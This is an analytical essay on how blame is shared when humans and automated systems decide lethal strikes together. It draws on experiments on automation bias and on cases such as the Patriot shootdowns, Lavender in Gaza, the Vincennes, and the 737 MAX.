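In the first experiment, 63% of those who saw the ratings first correctly judged both defendants whose ratings were correct, compared with 35% of those who judged first. In the second, the order made no reliable difference when the rating was correct. Agudo and colleagues conclude that correct support is less beneficial than it may seem, but they had removed the more ambiguous testimony from the second experiment, so people needed less help.

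Judging first can also make people too attached to their own view. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for abnormalities in X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Requiring operators to judge first could therefore prevent some wrongful strikes and cause others, depending on whether the operator or the system is more often right when they disagree.

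In both of these studies, the human made the final decision and no machine could block or change it, so judging first did not mean deciding first. A provisional judgement still matters for responsibility because it records what the person thought. If an operator writes "possible civilians", sees the label "rocket carrier" and approves the strike, they cannot claim that the danger never occurred to them. They would need to explain why they trusted the label over what they had seen. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the human decide, using AI for a second opinion, and having another person or a committee examine any disagreement. This would work in a prison or during a 20-minute countdown, but a 20-second countdown would hardly leave time for it.

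### Advice that people cannot check

The testimony in Agudo's experiments pointed clearly to one verdict, but operators often have much worse evidence. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people decide with poor evidence in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, and a humanoid robot agreed or disagreed. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, but not that its answers were random.

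In the first experiment, 135 students were right 72% of the time before hearing from the robot. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54%, little better than guessing. They almost never changed it when the robot agreed. Those who switched had been less confident from the start than those who kept their answer.

A person who is right 72% of the time should defer to a robot only if the robot is right more often. These participants never learned whether any answer was correct, so they could not tell how reliable they or the robot were. By Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's standard, they lacked good grounds for deferring. Still, they had good reason to doubt their own memory, and an equally unsure operator would deserve less blame than one who had seen the villagers clearly. The commander who gave the operator an untested adviser would have a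 weaker excuse than the operator.

People who trust what they see may pay little attention to a machine. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes 2024 experiments in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without an AI system that interpreted images. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, the system made no detectable difference to their decisions, apparently because they trusted their own perception. The scenes were fairly simple, so the result is compatible with Holbrook's. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that advice influences people most when they cannot check it and are therefore least able to catch a mistake.

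Time pressure makes it harder to check a machine's advice. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants detected fewer of the system's mistakes with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. This supports treating a shorter countdown as a better excuse for missing a mistake, even for operators who try to check every strike.

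### The power to adjust a recommendation

Giving people the power to change a machine's recommendation does not ensure that they will use that power well. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants in Switzerland predicted how American school students scored in a maths test. They chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were typically off by 15 to 20 percentiles. For 108 participants, the estimate automatically became their answer, while the other 184 could adjust it.

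Participants chose the model 66% of the time even when they could not adjust its estimates. Being able to adjust them raised that figure by seven percentage points and made participants more confident in their answers. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall. They were less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors, and tended to change those estimates less when they did.

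Participants controlled their answers in the sense that they could enter any number, but they could not tell which estimates needed changing. They also received no feedback. Douer and Meyer's students did get feedback, and still relied too much on their own judgement when they had an accurate system, so excessive obedience is not the only problem. An army that lets operators override a machine should find out whether they can recognise when to do so.

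### Military cadets and their advisers

Soldiers might resist a machine's advice better than students do, because they have learned to think about when force is justified. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who spent three months working with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21, did the same work in both cases, such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

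At the end, the cadets considered an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. They chose from five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about four million. Their adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured saving the soldiers. The cadets chose again, received the opposite advice to protect civilians, and made a final choice.

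After the first piece of advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same whether the advice came from the robot (20 of 41) or the human (10 of 21). Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed their answer again after the second piece of advice, and 16 returned to their original answer. Every cadet received advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked the same question again, but making a choice first clearly did not prevent many cadets from changing their answers.

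People can change their minds after hearing advice without showing automation bias. The advice drew attention to a consideration that reasonable people disagree about, and a cadet who thought it over and found it convincing was responding to reasons, as guidance control requires. Some cadets explained their choices by the number of deaths or a duty to protect, others by trust in their adviser. Trust is the more worrying explanation because, while it can be a good reason to believe an adviser's report of what is in a truck, it is a poor reason to accept that adviser's view of how many civilians it is right to kill.

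Salatino and colleagues gave soldiers a task closer to the operator's. Their 36 participants, cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, acted as drone pilots and decided whether to attack groups of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some rounds and clearly wrong in others. In the hardest rounds, attacking would endanger civilians or infrastructure, but holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 seconds or four, and worked with or without an AI system. The system's recommendation appeared after they had read the details but before they decided.

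Participants attacked in 96% of the clearly justified rounds, 2% of the clearly wrong ones and 60% of the hard ones. The paper reports no effect of AI advice or time pressure on these rates. This is only weak evidence that the advice made no difference, because it could have prevented some attacks and caused as many others. The researchers expected time pressure to make people rely too much on the system, but testing this would require counting how often people followed wrong advice, not just how often they attacked. In another experiment published in 2025, the same team varied the advice itself, and cadets' decisions in the hard cases shifted depending on whether the system was aggressive or cautious.

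Participants also rated how responsible they felt for each decision, from −100 to 100. The average was 75 without AI and 69 with it. It was 73 when they had 15 seconds to decide and 71 when they had four. These differences are small on a 200-point scale, and people with an AI adviser still felt largely responsible. Feeling less responsible under time pressure makes some sense, because someone with four seconds has less opportunity to think. The effect of the AI is harder to justify, because participants who received a recommendation had the same power to hold fire as those without one, and at least as much information.

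### The sense of agency and its measures

Researchers often explain such ratings with the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Asking people about it directly is unreliable because they tend to take credit for good results and distance themselves from bad ones. Psychologists also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. A person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People perceive the delay as shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when, for example, a magnetic pulse to the brain makes their finger move, so a shorter estimate suggests a stronger sense of agency.

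In one of the first studies to apply this measure to automation, Berberian and colleagues (2012) had people fly a simulated aircraft with different levels of automatic help. According to Salatino and colleagues, the participants' sense of agency fell as automation increased.

Soldiers may have a different baseline sense of agency from civilians. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) had participants give a partner painful electric shocks in return for money, either by choice or on an experimenter's orders. Participants estimated the delay between each key press and the tone it produced, with shorter estimates taken to indicate a stronger sense of agency. Among 39 civilian students, estimates were shorter when they chose freely than when they followed orders. The 38 first-year cadets showed no such difference, apparently because their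 sense of agency was low even when they were free to choose. A second study found no difference in privates or in another group of junior cadets, but did find one in senior cadets who had trained as officers for about five years. Officer training may restore the sense of agency, though the study compared different groups rather than following the same people through training.

Humans gave the orders in this study, so it cannot show how soldiers respond to machines. But it does illustrate why the sense of agency is a poor guide to blameworthiness. If a private and a student each freely chose to shock a partner for money, and the private perceived a longer delay before the tone, nobody would blame the private less for it. The feeling could still matter indirectly if people with a weak sense of agency were more willing to obey unlawful orders. Caspar and colleagues could not test this because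 hardly anyone disobeyed.

Sometimes people feel less responsible because they have less control. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, people read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. As AI involvement rose, their average sense of control fell from 5.1 to 3.3 on a seven-point scale, and the responsibility they assigned to the human fell from 5.6 to 3.9. But the stories described how much authority the human had, so the lower ratings may only show that participants understood the stories correctly.

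### One option or several

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people feel responsible only when they have a real choice. Its 274 online participants watched videos of ten flights by an autonomous delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each flight, something went wrong, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later, the screen displayed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one.

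The system left the correct action available in each of the first nine flights, but in the last flight every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that they, the system and its developer were responsible for the crash.

People with only one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less. Having six options instead of two made no difference. Ratings of the developer did not vary with the number of options. According to the abstract, ratings of the system did not vary either, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one option and six.

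Nobody in any group could have saved the last drone, but the participants did not know this. The groups felt different degrees of responsibility for the crash. People with several options felt more responsible, but they had also made more mistakes on earlier flights, since the group with one option could hardly choose wrongly. Those mistakes may explain some of the difference. These people may also have had reason to think that a better choice would have saved the last drone.

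The group with one option was somewhat like an operator under approval. But rejecting the action did not help the delivery drone, whereas an operator who rejects a strike saves the truck. A single available action can therefore still offer a real choice if refusing it achieves something. Faas and colleagues also warn designers against adding meaningless options to make people feel responsible. If an operator could choose which of three missiles to fire at the villagers' truck but could not hold fire, the choice might make them feel more responsible without letting them save anyone.

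A further difficulty is that the machine improved people's performance in this task only when it left them almost nothing to decide. People with one option decided better and faster than the other groups, but people with two did no better than people with six.

### When the machine acts on a human's choice

All these experiments leave the final choice to a person. Evidence about sequences in which the person decides first is much more indirect. Experiments on choice blindness resemble alteration because they change a person's choice after it is made. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring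 a face they had rejected. In 2012, Hall and colleagues used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers about moral issues, and 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals.

If operators behave the same way, one who ordered a strike on the rocket truck might not notice that the missile hit the villagers' truck instead, and might sincerely defend that target to investigators. This explanation would not make the operator responsible for choosing the villagers' truck, because they never chose it. But it could hide the machine's mistake and lead investigators to blame the operator, so an inquiry should compare the explanation with the logged order.

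The choice blindness experiments are a reason for caution about operators' testimony, but they don't show that operators usually miss such swaps. No machine took part in the experiments, and none of the choices hurt anyone. People may care little which of two faces they prefer, whereas a trained operator following a truck has a strong reason to notice a change. The two trucks also have different positions on a map. Noticing the swap matters for blame only if the operator still has time to divert the missile, or would withdraw the system before its next mistake.

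Coyle and colleagues (2012) studied something closer to a machine that completes what a person has begun. They gave people different amounts of computer help with moving a cursor and clicking. According to Salatino and colleagues' summary, the computer could help up to a certain point without taking away the sense of control. An operator might likewise still feel that a strike was theirs if the missile corrected its own course or switched targets. In both cases the feeling would be very weak evidence of authorship, and investigators would still have to find out what the operator ordered and what the machine changed.

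### Orders still untested with soldiers

In the experiments with soldiers, the machine gave advice and the soldier decided. When the system recommends an attack, the Belgian drone task is roughly like approval, since nothing happens unless the soldier fires. But none of these studies varied the order in which the human and the machine decided. Tossell's cadets always judged before they received advice, while Salatino's participants always saw the recommendation before deciding.

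None of the experiments had soldiers veto a strike that would otherwise go ahead or write an order hours in advance, and none used a machine that could block their orders or redirect their missiles. Comparing approval with a veto would be fairly easy. Soldiers could watch the same recordings with the same time to decide, and see the system's label on the screen in both cases. If they let more harmless trucks be destroyed under the veto, even though they recognised civilians equally well, that would be a reason to blame commanders for choosing a veto where approval was practical.

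Testing a machine block would require counting the wrongful orders that soldiers give, including those the machine stops. The researchers could tell half the soldiers that the system will block some attacks on civilians and the other half that every order will go through. Comparing how carefully the two groups checked the video would show whether soldiers come to rely on the block.

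## Cases from war and aviation

Armies have for decades used weapons whose decisions soldiers can only veto. When such a weapon kills the wrong people, investigators can sometimes establish whether the human or the machine decided first, what the second could have done, and how much time and information it had. The authorities often hold nobody responsible, regardless of who is blamed in public.

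### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and incoming missiles by radar, classifies them by computer and shoots them down. Hawley (2017) describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, and in automatic mode an operator can only veto it. Hawley, an army psychologist who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, says semi-automatic mode is too slow for ballistic missiles.

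During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the system classified the descending plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and launched a missile, which killed both men on the plane. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its course changed.

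The crew also had little information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the codes for one of the signals coalition aircraft used to identify themselves, and the Tornado's equipment for sending another had a fault that the two men on board did not know about. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

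It is unclear whether the crew approved the launch or chose not to veto it. The Ministry of Defence says they launched the missile, which sounds like approval. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic", and Hawley traces both shootdowns to the army's reliance on automatic mode. The distinction hardly matters for judging this crew, because they checked the target, believed a missile was coming and wanted to destroy it.

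US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The crew seem to have had a good excuse. They could have held fire, but they thought they had a minute to live, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

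After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, according to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director in charge at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a launch. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit the aircraft, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

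If Hawley is right, the standby rule had worked as a crude form of approval, and the director unknowingly turned it into a veto by giving the order. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight, since the crew probably never knew they had fired at a plane.

Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the plane for the same Iraqi missile and became more confident as their reports agreed, and that the command centre then ordered two launches. In this version a human deliberately ordered the launch on what looked like good evidence, whereas in Hawley's a human caused it by accident. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke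 launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details. Central Command again decided against disciplinary action. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

The soldiers trusted a system that was almost always right. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights. At that ratio, dangerously misclassifying just one flight in every 20,000 would produce about two false targets for every nine real ones. US Patriot units fired at 11 targets in the war, and two of them were allied aircraft.

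Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces these mistakes to designers, trainers and commanders. Tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem and trainers did not teach crews about it. The army put inexperienced people in key posts and encouraged them to trust the system without question. Hawley had warned against automatic mode in 1992, which gives him a reason to see the shootdowns as predictable, but an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also described the Patriot's poor record of identifying aircraft in earlier exercises and tests. The people who decided how to use the system therefore had years to learn about a risk that its crews had a minute to notice. That makes them better candidates for blame than the crews,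 though they too seem to have escaped formal punishment.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. This prevented further mistakes, but Hawley says it also took the Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval.

### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is the reported name of software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They described a machine-first sequence with approval, in which Lavender marked a man, an officer authorised the strike, and the air force bombed him, usually at home. At its peak, the system had marked 37,000 people.

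One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that each one was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He did this dozens of times a day and felt he added nothing but a stamp of approval.

The claimed error rate comes from a check early in the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found it was right about their links to Hamas 90% of the time. A 10% error rate would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were mistakes. The true figure could be higher, because officers said the army sometimes lowered the rating needed to become a target, and the system then picked out more police and civil defence workers.

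According to the same officer, most of these mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, so checking that the target was a man could not catch them. Officers who knew this and approved the strike anyway were reckless by Devitt's definition. They also have a weaker excuse than an operator facing a countdown, because the strike would not have happened if they had waited. But they may not have been free to wait. Abraham's sources said that superiors shouted at them for more targets and asked them to treat the system's output like an order.

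The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the *Guardian*. It said it had no AI system for identifying militants, and that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives required analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to assess the likely civilian harm of each strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

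Nobody outside the army can settle the dispute. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says outsiders cannot fully test them without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four of the army's digital tools used faulty data, but that finding does not show how long officers spent on each target.

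Who is to blame also depends on which account is true. If the army required independent verification, an officer who approved a strike after 20 seconds broke the rules, and the blame falls first on that officer and on any superior who knew. If the army had dropped the requirement, as the officers say, more of the blame falls on the commanders who dropped it. By defending its procedures, the army therefore exposes its own junior staff to more of the blame, as in a moral crumple zone.

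Many of the reported deaths did not depend on Lavender making a mistake. Two of the officers said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If that is true, people set the limit before officers approved any particular target, and a perfectly accurate system could have led to the same deaths among the families of real militants. People also made choices after Lavender marked a man and before the strike, such as adding names to a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a marked man came home. One officer said he had once added about 1,200 people on his own initiative, and that in retrospect this seemed a serious decision. No court or published inquiry appears to have decided who was responsible for a strike attributed to Lavender.

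### The USS Vincennes

The decision to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655 was more clearly a human one. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the plane and displayed its course, speed and altitude, but people decided what it was and whether to fire. The crew picked up a signal, probably from a military aircraft still at the airport, and thought it came from the airliner. They radioed warnings and got no answer. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered the launch about seven minutes after takeoff, and all 290 people on board the airliner died.

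Aegis showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew told Rogers it was descending towards the ship. The navy's investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had made the crew misread their screens. This is nearly the reverse of automation bias, because the crew would have done better to follow the machine. Rogers had full power to hold fire and more time than the Patriot crew, but he relied on what his subordinates told him.

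The US Navy punished nobody for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, even though a human identified the target and ordered the shot, which might seem to make it easier to hold somebody responsible. Senior officials dropped a recommendation to censure one officer, and in August 1988 the Defense Secretary approved the amended findings of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

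The navy was stricter after a similar mistake in December 2024, when the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook an American F/A-18 for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down. Both of the jet's crew survived. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the captain lost his post a month later, and the navy would not say what other action it had taken. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the investigation also criticised a lack of joint training, for which a captain is not solely responsible. Rogers kept his command after a far deadlier mistake, so formal punishment is a poor guide to how serious a mistake was.

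### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented human-first case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing gave it larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The software relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down while the pilots were trying to pull it up, which is a form of alteration.

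This happened on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and again on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

The pilots could counter the software with switches on the control column that moved the stabiliser the other way, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed over to his first officer, who did not counter it strongly enough to prevent the final dive. The pilots could also have cut electrical power to the stabiliser. Another crew had done so on the same aircraft the day before, with a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely.

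The Lion Air pilots had an override that worked, but Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and the faulty sensor set off several alarms at once. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct such a fault within a few seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator.

The Ethiopian pilots were better informed, because Boeing and the US regulator had issued warnings after the first crash. They did cut the power, but by then the plane was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, and the software pushed the nose down again.

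Whether this sequence is human-first depends on where one starts counting. The pilots chose to climb and the software then changed what the plane did, so the pilots decided first. But the pilots could respond each time the software moved the stabiliser, so each of those exchanges was machine-first with a human veto. The second description suited Boeing because it presented the pilots as the last people who could have prevented the crash.

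At first, Boeing emphasised that pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and pointed to the airline's maintenance. After the second crash, its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that the pilots had not completely followed procedures in some cases. As investigators learned more about the software, blame shifted towards Boeing. In 2019, Indonesia's investigators criticised the company's reliance on one sensor and its assumptions about pilots, as well as mistakes by the crew and maintenance staff. Ethiopia's final report in 2022 focused on MCAS. American investigators agreed that the software had contributed to the crash, but objected that the report said too little about what the pilots did.

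US prosecutors charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the regulator by misleading it about MCAS. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines, and prosecutors postponed the case. Boeing later agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected that deal. In November 2025 he dismissed the charge at the prosecutors' request, after they reached a new settlement with the company. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

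The case against Boeing concerned what its employees had told the regulator before either plane took off, not who acted last in the cockpit. This fits the view that an earlier choice can matter more than the order of the final actions. Flight recorders also preserved what the dead pilots had done, and civilian investigators in several countries published their findings. Few soldiers have such a public record of their actions. If the recordings had been a military secret, more of the blame might have stayed with the pilots.

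### Rifle sights that choose the moment of firing

With some rifle sights, the soldier marks a target and squeezes the trigger, and a computer then holds back the shot until it calculates that the bullet will hit. The American company TrackingPoint and the Israeli company Smart Shooter have sold such sights. The British and US armies have bought Smart Shooter's, largely for shooting down small drones.

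The soldier decides first, and the computer can then delay or withhold the shot. The computer does not choose whom to shoot, so a soldier who deliberately marks a civilian is as responsible as one who shoots a civilian with an ordinary rifle. The delay could still cause a wrongful death if a child runs in front of the target after the soldier squeezes the trigger. The soldier can cancel the shot by releasing the trigger, but may have only a fraction of a second to do so. Whether the soldier deserves blame would depend more on the decision to take the shot with children nearby than on the failure to cancel it.

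A fault in the computer could also send the bullet away from the target the shooter chose. In 2015, two security researchers broke into a TrackingPoint rifle over its wireless connection and changed its calculations so that it hit the neighboring target instead. They could also stop the rifle from firing, but could not make it fire unless somebody pulled the trigger. Nobody was hurt, and the researchers interfered on purpose, so the demonstration shows only that the rifle's calculations can be changed.

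Wrongful harm in war is much less well documented for such sights than for the Patriot. No public inquiry appears to have examined a killing in which the sight's timing of the shot was in dispute. The same is true of other machines that block or alter soldiers' orders, so the best evidence about cases where the human decides first comes from an airliner.

### Missing and secret cases

People investigate a weapon when it wrongly kills someone. They seldom investigate vetoes that worked or publish lists of wrongful strikes that operators refused to approve, so these cases cannot show how often human checks succeed. Cases are especially easy to miss when a human decides first and a machine can block the order. Nobody dies if the machine blocks an unlawful order, and if it blocks a justified one, a target such as a rocket truck escapes and any later deaths seem to be the enemy's doing.

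| Case | Decided first | Second party could | Time for the human check | Formal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Patriot system | Prevent the launch | About a minute | No discipline |
| F/A-18 | Patriot system | Keep launchers on standby or abort the missile | Very short | Reprimand recommended, but no discipline announced |
| Lavender, as officers describe it | Software | Refuse approval | About 20 seconds in practice | None known |
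| *Vincennes* | Crew, using the system's data | No machine check | About seven minutes | No punishment |
| 737 MAX | Pilots | Move the stabiliser against them | Minutes of repeated corrections | Boeing settled; one employee acquitted |

No court convicted an individual in any of these cases, whether the human or the machine decided first. The cases can't settle whether order affects formal responsibility, because they also differ in who died, who investigated and which country's law applied. Accident investigators usually try to prevent the next crash rather than assign blame, and when a military inquiry finds no negligence, one part of an armed force has judged another. The full reports on the Patriot by the Defense Science Board and the Army's boards of inquiry are classified.

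Secrecy can hide even the order in which humans and machines made their decisions. On 28 February 2026, US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, and most of what is public comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. They said that the main US targeting database still listed the site as a military facility, although an analyst had recorded changes there in 2019. Staff prepared targets with Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays the officials' claims that Maven cut hours of work to minutes and that some staff expected it to notice outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying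 data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on the Minab school was a war crime by the United States, but that finding does not settle which people were to blame. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. It also leaves open whether Maven proposed the school as a target or processed one that people had already chosen. If Maven proposed it, people failed to catch the machine's mistake, whereas if people chose it, they made the mistake themselves and wrongly expected a machine to catch it.
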